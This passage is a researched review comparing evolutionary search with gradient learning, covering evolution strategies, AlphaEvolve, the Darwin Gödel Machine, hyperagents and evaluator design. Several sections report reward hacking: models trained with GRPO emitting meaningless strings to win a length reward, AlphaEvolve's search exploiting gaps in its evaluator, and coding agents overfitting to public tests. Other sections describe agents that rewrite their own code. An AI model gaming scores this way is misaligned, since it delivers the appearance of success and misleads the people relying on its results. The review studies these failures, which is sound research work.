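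Earle and colleagues judged the human collection more evocative and diverse. They also traced the ancestors of two similar pictures of cars, one from each collection. The human line went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The models' line went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a bonnet ornament and then a car, so most of its steps stayed close to the same subject.

They measured the visual spread of each collection by choosing 100 representative images and finding how large a circle around each was needed to cover all the others. A larger radius means more variety. They measured the spread of the images' meanings in a similar way, using written captions.

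| How the images were selected | Visual spread | Spread of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| By the model, with its default settings | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| By the model, with 25% random choices | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| Entirely at random | 0.610 | 0.700 |
| By the model, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 |

With the default settings, the model's choices produced hardly more variety than random ones, though the images looked slightly more like common objects. Models with a memory of one previous step produced more variety than those given only the current images, but with a memory of ten steps, visual spread fell from 0.614 to 0.512.

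The greatest variety came from giving the models different personalities written by a language model. This increased both measures without reducing the measured quality of the images. However, the collections also filled up with vague, noisy images, some of which may have scored well because of weaknesses in the models that rated them.

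## Evolution and gradient learning compared on the same problems

Researchers have directly compared how well evolution and gradient learning perform on the same tasks, first with video games and simulated robots and later with language models. Systems such as POET and XLand do not provide this comparison, because each keeps changing the tasks while training with only one method.

Gradient learning works best when the program can calculate the exact slope of the error. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the program usually can't do this, because the rewards also depend on a game or a simulated world. Gradient methods for reinforcement learning therefore vary the agent's actions at random and make the actions that led to rewards more likely. Evolution strategies vary the agent's parameters instead. Both methods have only a noisy estimate of the slope, so evolution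 is at less of a disadvantage in reinforcement learning than elsewhere.

### Atari games and simulated robots

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI, 2017) compared evolution strategies with A3C, a gradient method, on 51 Atari games. Evolution strategies trained on a billion frames of each game and A3C on 320 million, but the two needed about the same amount of computing, mainly because evolution strategies do no backpropagation. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28.

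Evolution strategies also finished much sooner, in about an hour on 720 processors, while A3C took a day. They can use so many processors because the processors hardly need to communicate. Each one tests its own perturbation and sends the others only the score. All the processors have the same list of random seeds, so they can recreate each other's perturbations and make the same update. With most gradient methods, they would have to exchange a number for every parameter. On a harder task, teaching a simulated humanoid to walk, evolution strategies took 11 hours on 18 processor cores, about as long as reinforcement learning, and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

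Evolution strategies can need more data even when they save time. Salimans and colleagues measured how much simulated experience evolution strategies needed to match TRPO, another gradient method, on six control tasks.

| Task | Experience needed, as a multiple of TRPO's |
|---|---|
| Swimming | 0.3 |
| Running on two legs (half-cheetah) | 0.6 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.9 |
| Balancing a jointed pole | 1.2 |
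| Hopping on one leg | 6.9 |
| Walking on two legs | 7.9 |

Needing extra experience matters little in a fast simulator but would be a serious handicap for a real robot. The results also depended on the network's design. In some Atari games, perturbed copies of a standard network tended to take the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores were no use for selecting among them. The researchers had to add a step that made the network more sensitive to small changes in the image.

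Evolution strategies still estimate a slope. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) tested a genetic algorithm that does not. The algorithm kept the best of about a thousand networks, copied them with random changes to their parameters, and repeated the process. Each network had more than four million parameters, and many researchers had assumed that a method this simple would fail at that size. The paper compared the algorithm with published results on 13 Atari games.

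| Method | Frames per game | Training time | Games with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (gradient) | 200 million | 7–10 days | 3 |
| A3C (gradient, longer run) | 1 billion | 4 days | 4 |
| Evolution strategies | 1 billion | 1 hour on 720 cores | 3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1 billion | 1 hour on 720 cores, or 4 hours on one desktop | 3 |

The four methods did about equally well, but their results are less impressive when compared with random search. Such and colleagues generated networks entirely at random and kept the best one, which beat DQN on three games, evolution strategies on three and A3C on six. In Frostbite, where the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving blocks of ice, random search took under an hour to find a network with a median score of 3,170 in new tests. DQN had averaged 797 after more than a week of training. Some of these games were therefore easier than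 the gradient methods' poor scores had suggested.

The genetic algorithm beat random search on all 13 games, and clearly on nine, so selection did contribute. On humanoid walking, it took about 15 times as long as evolution strategies and did slightly worse. In a maze that the agent saw from above, the genetic algorithm, evolution strategies and two gradient methods all failed when they were rewarded for getting close to the goal. The genetic algorithm reached the goal when it used novelty search instead. In that maze, the choice of reward mattered more than whether the search used gradients.

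### Fine-tuning language models

The noise in an evolution strategy's estimate grows with the number of parameters, so few researchers expected the method to work on language models with billions of them. Earlier studies had used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters at most. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used a population of only 30 to fine-tune models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, which these models had done by gradient learning.

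The main test compared evolution strategies with two gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. GRPO has the model write several answers to a question and makes the better ones more likely. All the methods tested the same number of answers. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, GRPO by 21 and PPO by 18.

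Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for answers about as long as the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to write short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised them for moving too far from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies gave sensible answers without the penalty. The researchers suggest that this is because evolution strategies reward the average performance of many nearby parameter settings, so a trick that works at only one setting scores badly.

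*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Countdown test on two of the smaller models and got a different result.

| Model and study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
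| Llama 1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The largest change is in GRPO's scores, which suggests that much of evolution's original lead came from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues mention differences in implementation, settings and scoring as possible causes. They also tested both models on three sets of mathematics problems. In total, GRPO won seven of the eight comparisons, usually by four points or less.

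They found a larger difference in what the models forgot. While training the Qwen model on Countdown, they also tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy stopped improving after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, evolution strategies had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. These results cover one model and one older skill, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

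The parameters moved about as far as the theory of the estimator predicts. With a billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the random part of an update is several thousand times as large as the useful part. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) argues that an update can still achieve the greatest possible improvement in reward if the random part is small enough that the reward's curvature does not matter. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the reward curves in only a few directions during fine-tuning, so most random movement is harmless. But a direction that makes no difference to Countdown may matter for common sense, which would explain the forgetting.

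*Hyper-ES* (2026) calls the direct use of evolution strategies on language models "ineffective and unstable", because the random movements accumulate. It proposes searching only among combinations of directions already known to reduce the error. *DART-ES* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It gives more weight to problems that the model solves only some of the time, and reports using less time and memory than a common low-memory form of GRPO.

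Even a population of 30 may be larger than necessary. Programs often rescale the scores in each population to a standard spread. With two members, this always turns the scores into +1 and −1, however far apart they were. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that turning off the rescaling kept a two-member run from collapsing.

All these experiments start from a model already trained by gradient learning, which may explain much of their success. *Neural Thickets* (2026) perturbed a model at random many times, kept the best copies and let them vote on each answer. This even simpler method was competitive with PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies on large, well-trained models. In small models, useful perturbations were so rare that finding them required a method such as gradient descent.

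Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but questioned the explanation. On most reasoning tasks, they did at least as well by leaving the parameters unchanged and adding random numbers to the model's scores for possible next words. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. Under either explanation, most of the ability was in the model before the search began.

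### Training a language model from nothing

A network with random parameters is a much harder starting point, and there is far less evidence about it. The best comparison is in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025), which first required a way to make large populations practical. A layer of a language model may contain a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, so an ordinary perturbation requires almost 17 million random numbers. The paper's method, EGGROLL, can draw just one random number for each row and one for each column, 8,192 in all, and fill each cell with the product of its row and column numbers. This greatly restricts each perturbation, but not the average over a large population. For billion-parameter models with large populations, it made training about a hundred times as fast.

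Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that at this width the shortcut increases the random variation in the estimate by only about 0.1%, if the score is roughly linear nearby.

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model, with six layers of width 256, to predict text one character at a time. The model uses only whole-number arithmetic, so it takes little compute to run but is hard to train with gradients. For comparison, they used plain gradient descent to train a Transformer, the usual design for language models, with the same number of layers and width. Both models trained on the same amount of text at each step.

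| | EGGROLL | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Error, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 3.40 | 3.58 |
| Population | 1,048,576 | none |
| GPU time | about 180 | 1 |

Evolution strategies learned more from the same text but needed about 180 times as much computing. With that much computing, gradient descent could have trained a larger network or used more data. The experiment also used plain gradient descent rather than the more effective variants, such as Adam, that developers normally use to train Transformers. It shows that evolution strategies can train a small language model from scratch, but gives no reason to think that they use computing efficiently.

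Evolution fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters using a population of 30, while the best result from training a tiny model from scratch used a population of more than a million. Training the tiny model on the same data with a population of two gave much worse results. These findings fit the theory that the computation needed depends on how many directions in parameter space matter, if pretraining leaves only a few that matter for a new task.

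*EA4LLM* (2025) reports that evolution strategies with a population of 30 steadily reduced the error when pretraining models of up to 32 billion parameters. For models of 4 billion or more, they used less than a quarter of the memory of gradient training. However, a falling error does not show that such a run would ever produce a useful model, and the paper acknowledges that the method's gradient estimates can be noisier than true gradients.

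### The structure inside the networks

Evolution could still be worth the computation it takes if it produced better-organised networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, compares networks that Picbreeder's users bred with networks that gradient descent trained to draw the same images, including the Skull. Each neuron has a value at every point of the image, so the researchers could display its values as a picture.

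The two kinds of network drew nearly identical images in very different ways. In the evolved Skull, single neurons corresponded to meaningful parts or symmetries, and changing one parameter could open or close the mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the image in ways that made little sense. The researchers call its structure fractured, because information about one feature is scattered across separate parts, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that large models may have the same flaw, which could make it harder for them to generalise, create and keep learning.

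The evidence for this broad hypothesis comes from only a few images and very small networks. The comparison also changes several things at once. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and their ancestors produced many other images. People chose which of these images to keep, and probably preferred changes that looked meaningful. The networks trained by gradient descent had a fixed size and were each given one finished image, which contains no information about how a mouth opens.

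Any of these differences, rather than mutation, could have produced the tidier structure. Researchers could separate their effects by using gradient descent to train one network on each of the Skull's ancestors in turn, or by letting people guide a gradient-based search. Until they do, the result is better evidence for the value of Picbreeder's indirect path and its human users than for evolution as a way of adjusting parameters.

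### Searches that discover learning methods

Evolution can be useful without adjusting a network's parameters. On Earth it found an inner algorithm that learns, and researchers have tried to automate the search for such algorithms. Their results bear on AI researcher Steven Byrnes's claim that people will invent the learning algorithms themselves.

*AutoML-Zero* (2020) describes an evolutionary search that started with empty programs. The search changed the programs at random and kept those that learned best on small tasks. People chose the tasks and the mathematical operations that programs could use, but they did not supply a neural network or a learning rule. On data that other networks had labelled, the search discovered neural networks trained by gradient descent.

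The researchers then ran the search on harder tasks, in which programs had to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs. The best evolved programs did better than simple hand-designed two-layer networks, which were themselves far from the best image classifiers of the time. When the researchers started from an existing algorithm instead, the search adapted it to the task, for example by making the learning steps shrink over time when a task required fast progress. *AutoML-Zero* is therefore evidence that evolution can discover gradient learning, at least when people supply suitable operations and tasks on which programs can be tested quickly.

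*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) used program search for a narrower job, improving the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), this search was evolutionary, but it did not start from nothing. It began with a working program, restarted at intervals, tested promising candidates in stages and simplified the result. The rule it found is called Lion:

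u = sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g), then w ← w − ηu and m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

Here w is a parameter, g is its current slope, m is a running average of earlier slopes, η is the step size, and β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly old slopes fade. If m is 0.5, g is −2 and β₁ is 0.9, the weighted sum is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, which is positive, so Lion lowers w by η. The sign function keeps only the direction, so Lion would lower w by the same amount if the sum were 25.

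Lion stores less information than Adam, the standard hand-designed rule. It cut the computing needed to train image generators by a factor of up to 2.3 and did about as well as Adam or better on language models. In some settings the improvement was small or statistically uncertain. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) later used a separate evolutionary search to find another rule based on signs, although it tested candidates in runs of only 500 steps. With Lion, evolution improved gradient learning but did not replace it, because every update still needs the slope.

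DeepMind's discovered rule for reinforcement learning had the most impressive results of the three, but its outer search used gradients rather than evolution. *disco rl*, the project page for a *Nature* paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), describes a system that learned how agents should update their behaviour and predictions from the experience of a population of agents in many environments. These agents did not compete to reproduce. The system used gradients to work out how changes to the rule would affect the agents' rewards, and adjusted the rule accordingly.

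People supplied the environments, the agents' networks and the general form of the rule, but the system learned what some of the predictions should be about. Some came to be about upcoming large rewards, and others about how varied the agent's future actions would be.

The rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat all existing hand-designed rules on those games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its typical score as 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked on games that weren't used to discover it, including NetHack, and a version trained on more varied environments did even better.

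These three projects had different tasks, budgets and starting points, so they don't show whether gradients also make the better outer search. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers had rarely compared ways of discovering such algorithms with one another.

### The limits of fixed goals

In every one of these experiments except Picbreeder, someone chose the score in advance, whether it was points in a game, correct answers or low error on text. The experiments can therefore show which method reaches a chosen goal with less data, time or computing. They can't test whether evolution would keep producing new forms without a goal, because gradient learning needs someone to define an error or a reward first.

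Evolution strategies are an especially poor test of that possibility. At every step they merge the whole population into one set of parameters and then create new variants around it, so two lineages can never develop separately, compete or become part of each other's environment, as the hosts and parasites did in Tierra. They also keep no archive to preserve low-scoring variants that might lead to better ones. If open-ended evolution depends on interacting lineages and on preserving such variants, making evolution strategies as efficient as gradient learning would not solve it.

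## Evolutionary search in which language models propose the changes

The best-known evolutionary systems of the last three years use a language model instead of random mutation to rewrite programs, and an automatic evaluator to score them. Unlike the evolution strategies in the previous section, they keep an archive of promising programs as starting points for later changes, as MAP-Elites does.

A model trained on human-written code is much more likely than random mutation to produce code that runs, and it can draw on published methods. Each call to the model takes far more computation than flipping a bit, but the search needs far fewer attempts.

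### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) credits it with new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the most points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. FunSearch also found better rules for packing items into containers. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to FunSearch and compares the two systems.

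| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs the model writes | Millions | Thousands |
| Language model | Small, with no benefit from a larger one | State-of-the-art, with better results from stronger models |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |

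To use AlphaEvolve, a person writes the evaluator and a simple working program, and marks which parts of the program may change. The person can also supply equations or research papers. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. It picks a parent program from the archive, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs, their scores and the instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes, usually as passages of code to find and new text to put in their place.
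4. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the new program on the evaluator, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail cheaply.
5. It stores promising programs in the archive with their scores.

In one example from the paper, a language model has to improve a program that classifies images. The prompt contains the current version, which is right 86.2% of the time, and an earlier one that was right 79.6% of the time. The model replies that a larger network with more protection against overfitting should do better. It increases the number of blocks of layers from three to six and replaces the Adam optimiser with a variant that keeps the parameters small. These changes are standard advice in machine learning, but random mutation would almost never make them together.

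For many mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search method rather than the answer. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and its score is the quality of what it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore produce a program that quickly searches millions of candidates. Programs that evolve early tend to make large improvements from poor starting points, and later ones specialise in fine adjustments.

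### Results in mathematics and engineering

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Most of the improvements they list are small.

| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (lower is better) | 49 | 48 |
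| Spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Total radius of 26 circles packed into a unit square (higher is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 |
| A bound on the sums and differences of finite sets (higher is better) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

The matrix result, a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, attracted the most attention. The school method takes 4³ = 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using his method at two levels handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7² = 49. Larger matrices can be split into blocks, so a small saving compounds. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of the new method take 48⁵, or about 255 million multiplications, against 282 million for Strassen's.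 Novikov and colleagues note that other methods already used fewer than 49, but those methods do not work on blocks.

The saving applies to complex numbers. When the matrices contain real numbers, the new method still produces complex numbers in its intermediate steps, and multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. The method therefore saves no multiplications for real matrices of any practical size.

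The program AlphaEvolve started from already searched for matrix methods by gradient learning with Adam. Over 15 mutations, the language model made changes such as adding random noise to help exploration and altering the error to favour whole and half numbers. Gradient learning trained the language model that proposed these changes and also did much of the searching inside the program that evolved.

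In engineering, AlphaEvolve found a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Novikov and colleagues, the formula recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix routine used to train Gemini, Google's language model, by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. (These figures imply that the routine had taken about 5% of the time.) It made part of another model's code 32% faster and removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, although standard design tools found the circuit improvement independently.

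The company took these measurements on its own systems. Its accounts of how much work AlphaEvolve saved on the matrix routine also conflict. The paper describes months of engineering reduced to days, while the announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes weeks reduced to days. Gemini also proposes AlphaEvolve's mutations, so AlphaEvolve helped to train a model that it relies on, but a 1% saving is far from runaway self-improvement.

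### What later work on AlphaEvolve found

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. It matched the best known results on most of them, improved several and fell short on others. They conclude that it excels at finding constructions that need only the right combination of standard ideas, which nobody had spent the time to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insight.

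Some of AlphaEvolve's constructions were useful even when they were not the best possible. In one problem about sets of points, it built complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians simplified the approach by hand, added ideas from probability, and found a better construction than any known before.

Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have improved on some of the original paper's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so such comparisons must use its published scores and cannot give both systems the same budget.

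### Agents that edit their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that people give it, but it does not rewrite itself. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing.

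The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools and instructions. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The language model never changes. In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system tests the resulting child and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

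Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 cycles on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether agents can fix problems in real software, and Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages.

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during evolution | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
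| SWE-bench, with a newer language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with another company's model (o3-mini) | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The best agent's Polyglot score fell from 38.0% on 50 tasks to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which is a familiar effect of selection. An agent that scores best on 50 tasks is probably good, but it may also have been lucky. About two-thirds of the improvement remained. The gains also carried over to other language models and between the two benchmarks, though less strongly in one direction.

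The agents gained practical abilities, such as viewing only selected lines of a file, or making several attempts at a task and using a model to choose the best. The result on SWE-bench was comparable to that of the best open-source agent the benchmark's organisers had checked, but below those of the best commercial agents of the time. One run took about two weeks.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the first agent made all the changes, so improved agents could not help improve later ones. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and it made very little progress on SWE-bench. With the full system, the ancestors of the best agent included two that scored lower than their parents, much as harmful mutations occurred on the way to EQU in Avida.

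The control without an archive removes both the variety of stored agents and the ability to go back after a bad change, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding can also get better at improving itself. This would not hold if the agents were learning to write poetry. The system also has a fixed, human-written step that turns test results into an instruction about what to improve.

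*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed both restrictions. A hyperagent is a single program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself. The first version was deliberately simple, with a task agent that made a single call to a language model.

The researchers tested the system on coding, reviewing scientific papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, although nobody had designed them for coding. They did significantly better than the older system on paper reviews and robot rewards, but not significantly better than versions of it that the researchers had adapted to each task. Runs without self-improvement, or without the archive of earlier agents, made little or no progress.

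The researchers also tested whether the system had learned to improve things in general. They took hyperagents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and used them to produce agents for grading mathematics. The hyperagents remained effective, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent. Over the earlier runs, the meta agents had added a lasting memory and a record of how well each version performed, both of which are useful for almost any project that involves repeated trials.

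This is good evidence that such a system can improve its own method of improvement, but not that the process speeds itself up. The researchers say they have not established unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. People still chose the tasks, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents, and the language model stayed the same throughout.

Other systems change different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides evolution by a measure of a whole clade (an agent and its descendants). This is a direct way to look for stepping stones, because an agent with a mediocre score may still have excellent descendants. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies evolutionary search to AI research. It adds a structured store of existing knowledge and a component that analyses results, and reports that together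 they let the search start quickly and keep improving. The paper expects human scientists to concentrate on defining problems, so the goals would still come from people rather than from evolution.

### How much the evolutionary part adds

Novikov and colleagues tested whether a strong language model could find many of these programs just by trying often enough. They gave the model the same initial program every time instead of earlier successes, and the results were clearly worse on both matrix multiplication and the problem of touching spheres. Performance on matrix multiplication also fell when they used only a small language model or left the background information out of the prompt.

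*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found much less benefit from elaborate evolutionary methods. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve, with two simple procedures. Repeated sampling asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully and asks for another batch. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and the same short instructions.

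| Problem | AlphaEvolve (reported) | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching spheres in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| An autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
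| An uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Of nine problems, repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling on six. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

Sequential sampling still has variation and inheritance, because new programs build on old ones. But it doesn't select by score, so a poor program that runs is as likely to influence the next batch as a good one. Its success therefore casts more doubt on complicated rules for choosing parents than on the value of building on earlier work. However, repeated sampling doesn't build on earlier work, and it still did as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems.

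Comparisons limited to $20 cannot settle whether evolution helps. On the touching-spheres problem, AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, while none of the cheaper searches passed 438. A larger budget, expert advice or evolution could explain the gap, and the ablation by Novikov and colleagues suggests that evolution explains some of it. Evolution probably matters most when a problem needs a long series of improvements and the budget is large enough to make them. Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

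How people set up a problem can matter more than which search method they use. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve its standard instructions for circle packing, which contain expert hints, it found the best known packing in all three runs, but with minimal instructions it did so in one of three. They then rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that the search covered a larger class of functions. All three methods improved the result from 0.3521 to 0.3482, about 20 times AlphaEvolve's original improvement from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

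Georgiev and colleagues had a similar experience with a problem about finding small sets of points in a finite plane. AlphaEvolve did poorly until they told it what size was possible. It then immediately found much smaller sets, without being told how, and eventually matched the known result. They report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better for users who were experts in the problem.

### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

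AlphaEvolve can discard a language model's mistakes only if the evaluator detects them. Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited gaps in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. For example, if a solution must be a function that is never negative, an evaluator that checks only a finite list of points would accept a function that dips below zero between them. This is the same kind of failure as the aircraft brakes that scored perfectly because of a storage error, but a language model may find such gaps sooner than random mutation would.

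An evaluator also has to reward partial progress toward a solution. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. A score that counted only touching pairs would not change as two cylinders moved closer together, so Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on the distances between cylinders, and the search ran faster and gave better results.

Sometimes the evaluator is accurate but covers too few cases. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, including ShinkaEvolve. In programming contests, the systems could see their scores on public tests but not on the private tests that decide the ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems they attempted. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve raised its public score and lost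 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while a system called OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

Chance can mislead the search as well. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design workflows for solving competition mathematics with a language model. The searches measured each workflow only three times and tended to select ones that had scored well by luck. On new problems, all the selected workflows did worse than simply asking the model several times and taking its most common answer.

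Building a good evaluator can therefore be much of the work. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems already consisted of maximizing or minimizing one number. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the unstated constraints and the rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An automatic evaluator may not be possible for tasks that need physical experiments, so Novikov and colleagues exclude them.

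### Lost variety and plateaus

Language models tend to repeat what they have seen before. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines of code added during a search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted. This happened in nearly every run. The most common type of edit adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

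Most of the programs they produced also did not lead to the best one. Each run lasted 100 cycles, but the best program was typically only six edits away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. The best program had appeared by about three-quarters of the way through in half of the mathematical runs, and by the midpoint in half of the contest runs. Pelleriti and colleagues call the usual pattern "jackpot-then-flat".

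A run of a hundred cycles is short compared with an AlphaEvolve search, which tries thousands of programs, so some of these runs might have improved again later. The repetition is better evidence of a problem than the flat scores, because a search that keeps restoring deleted code is using cycles without trying anything new.

Several systems try to preserve variety. AlphaEvolve's archive divides programs into partly separate populations, and Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved the result even when they cared about only one. Georgiev and colleagues found that a mixture of strong and weak language models sometimes did better than strong models alone, possibly because the weaker ones produced different approaches. On one simple problem, using only a cheap model cost the least overall: it needed about twice as many calls, but each cost a small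 fraction as much. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

A changing goal is another possible remedy. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight for memory. In each round, the system evolved a new program to defeat all the winners of earlier rounds, so the task changed as opponents accumulated. The programs became better at surviving against opponents in general, but separate runs converged on similar behaviour. The earlier winners also never adapted to the new programs, whereas the hosts and parasites in Tierra adapted to each other.

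Gideoni and colleagues argue that current systems have only a "confined" open-endedness. The programming language these systems use can express any program, but people decide how the problem is formulated, what knowledge goes in the prompt and how solutions are evaluated, and these choices often matter most. A system could keep finding better circle packings for years without posing a different problem.

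### Breeders and ecosystems

These systems are closer to animal breeding than to evolution in the wild. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (*PNAS*, April 2026), discusses AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve by natural selection. It distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control which systems reproduce, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from the open environment where the systems operate.

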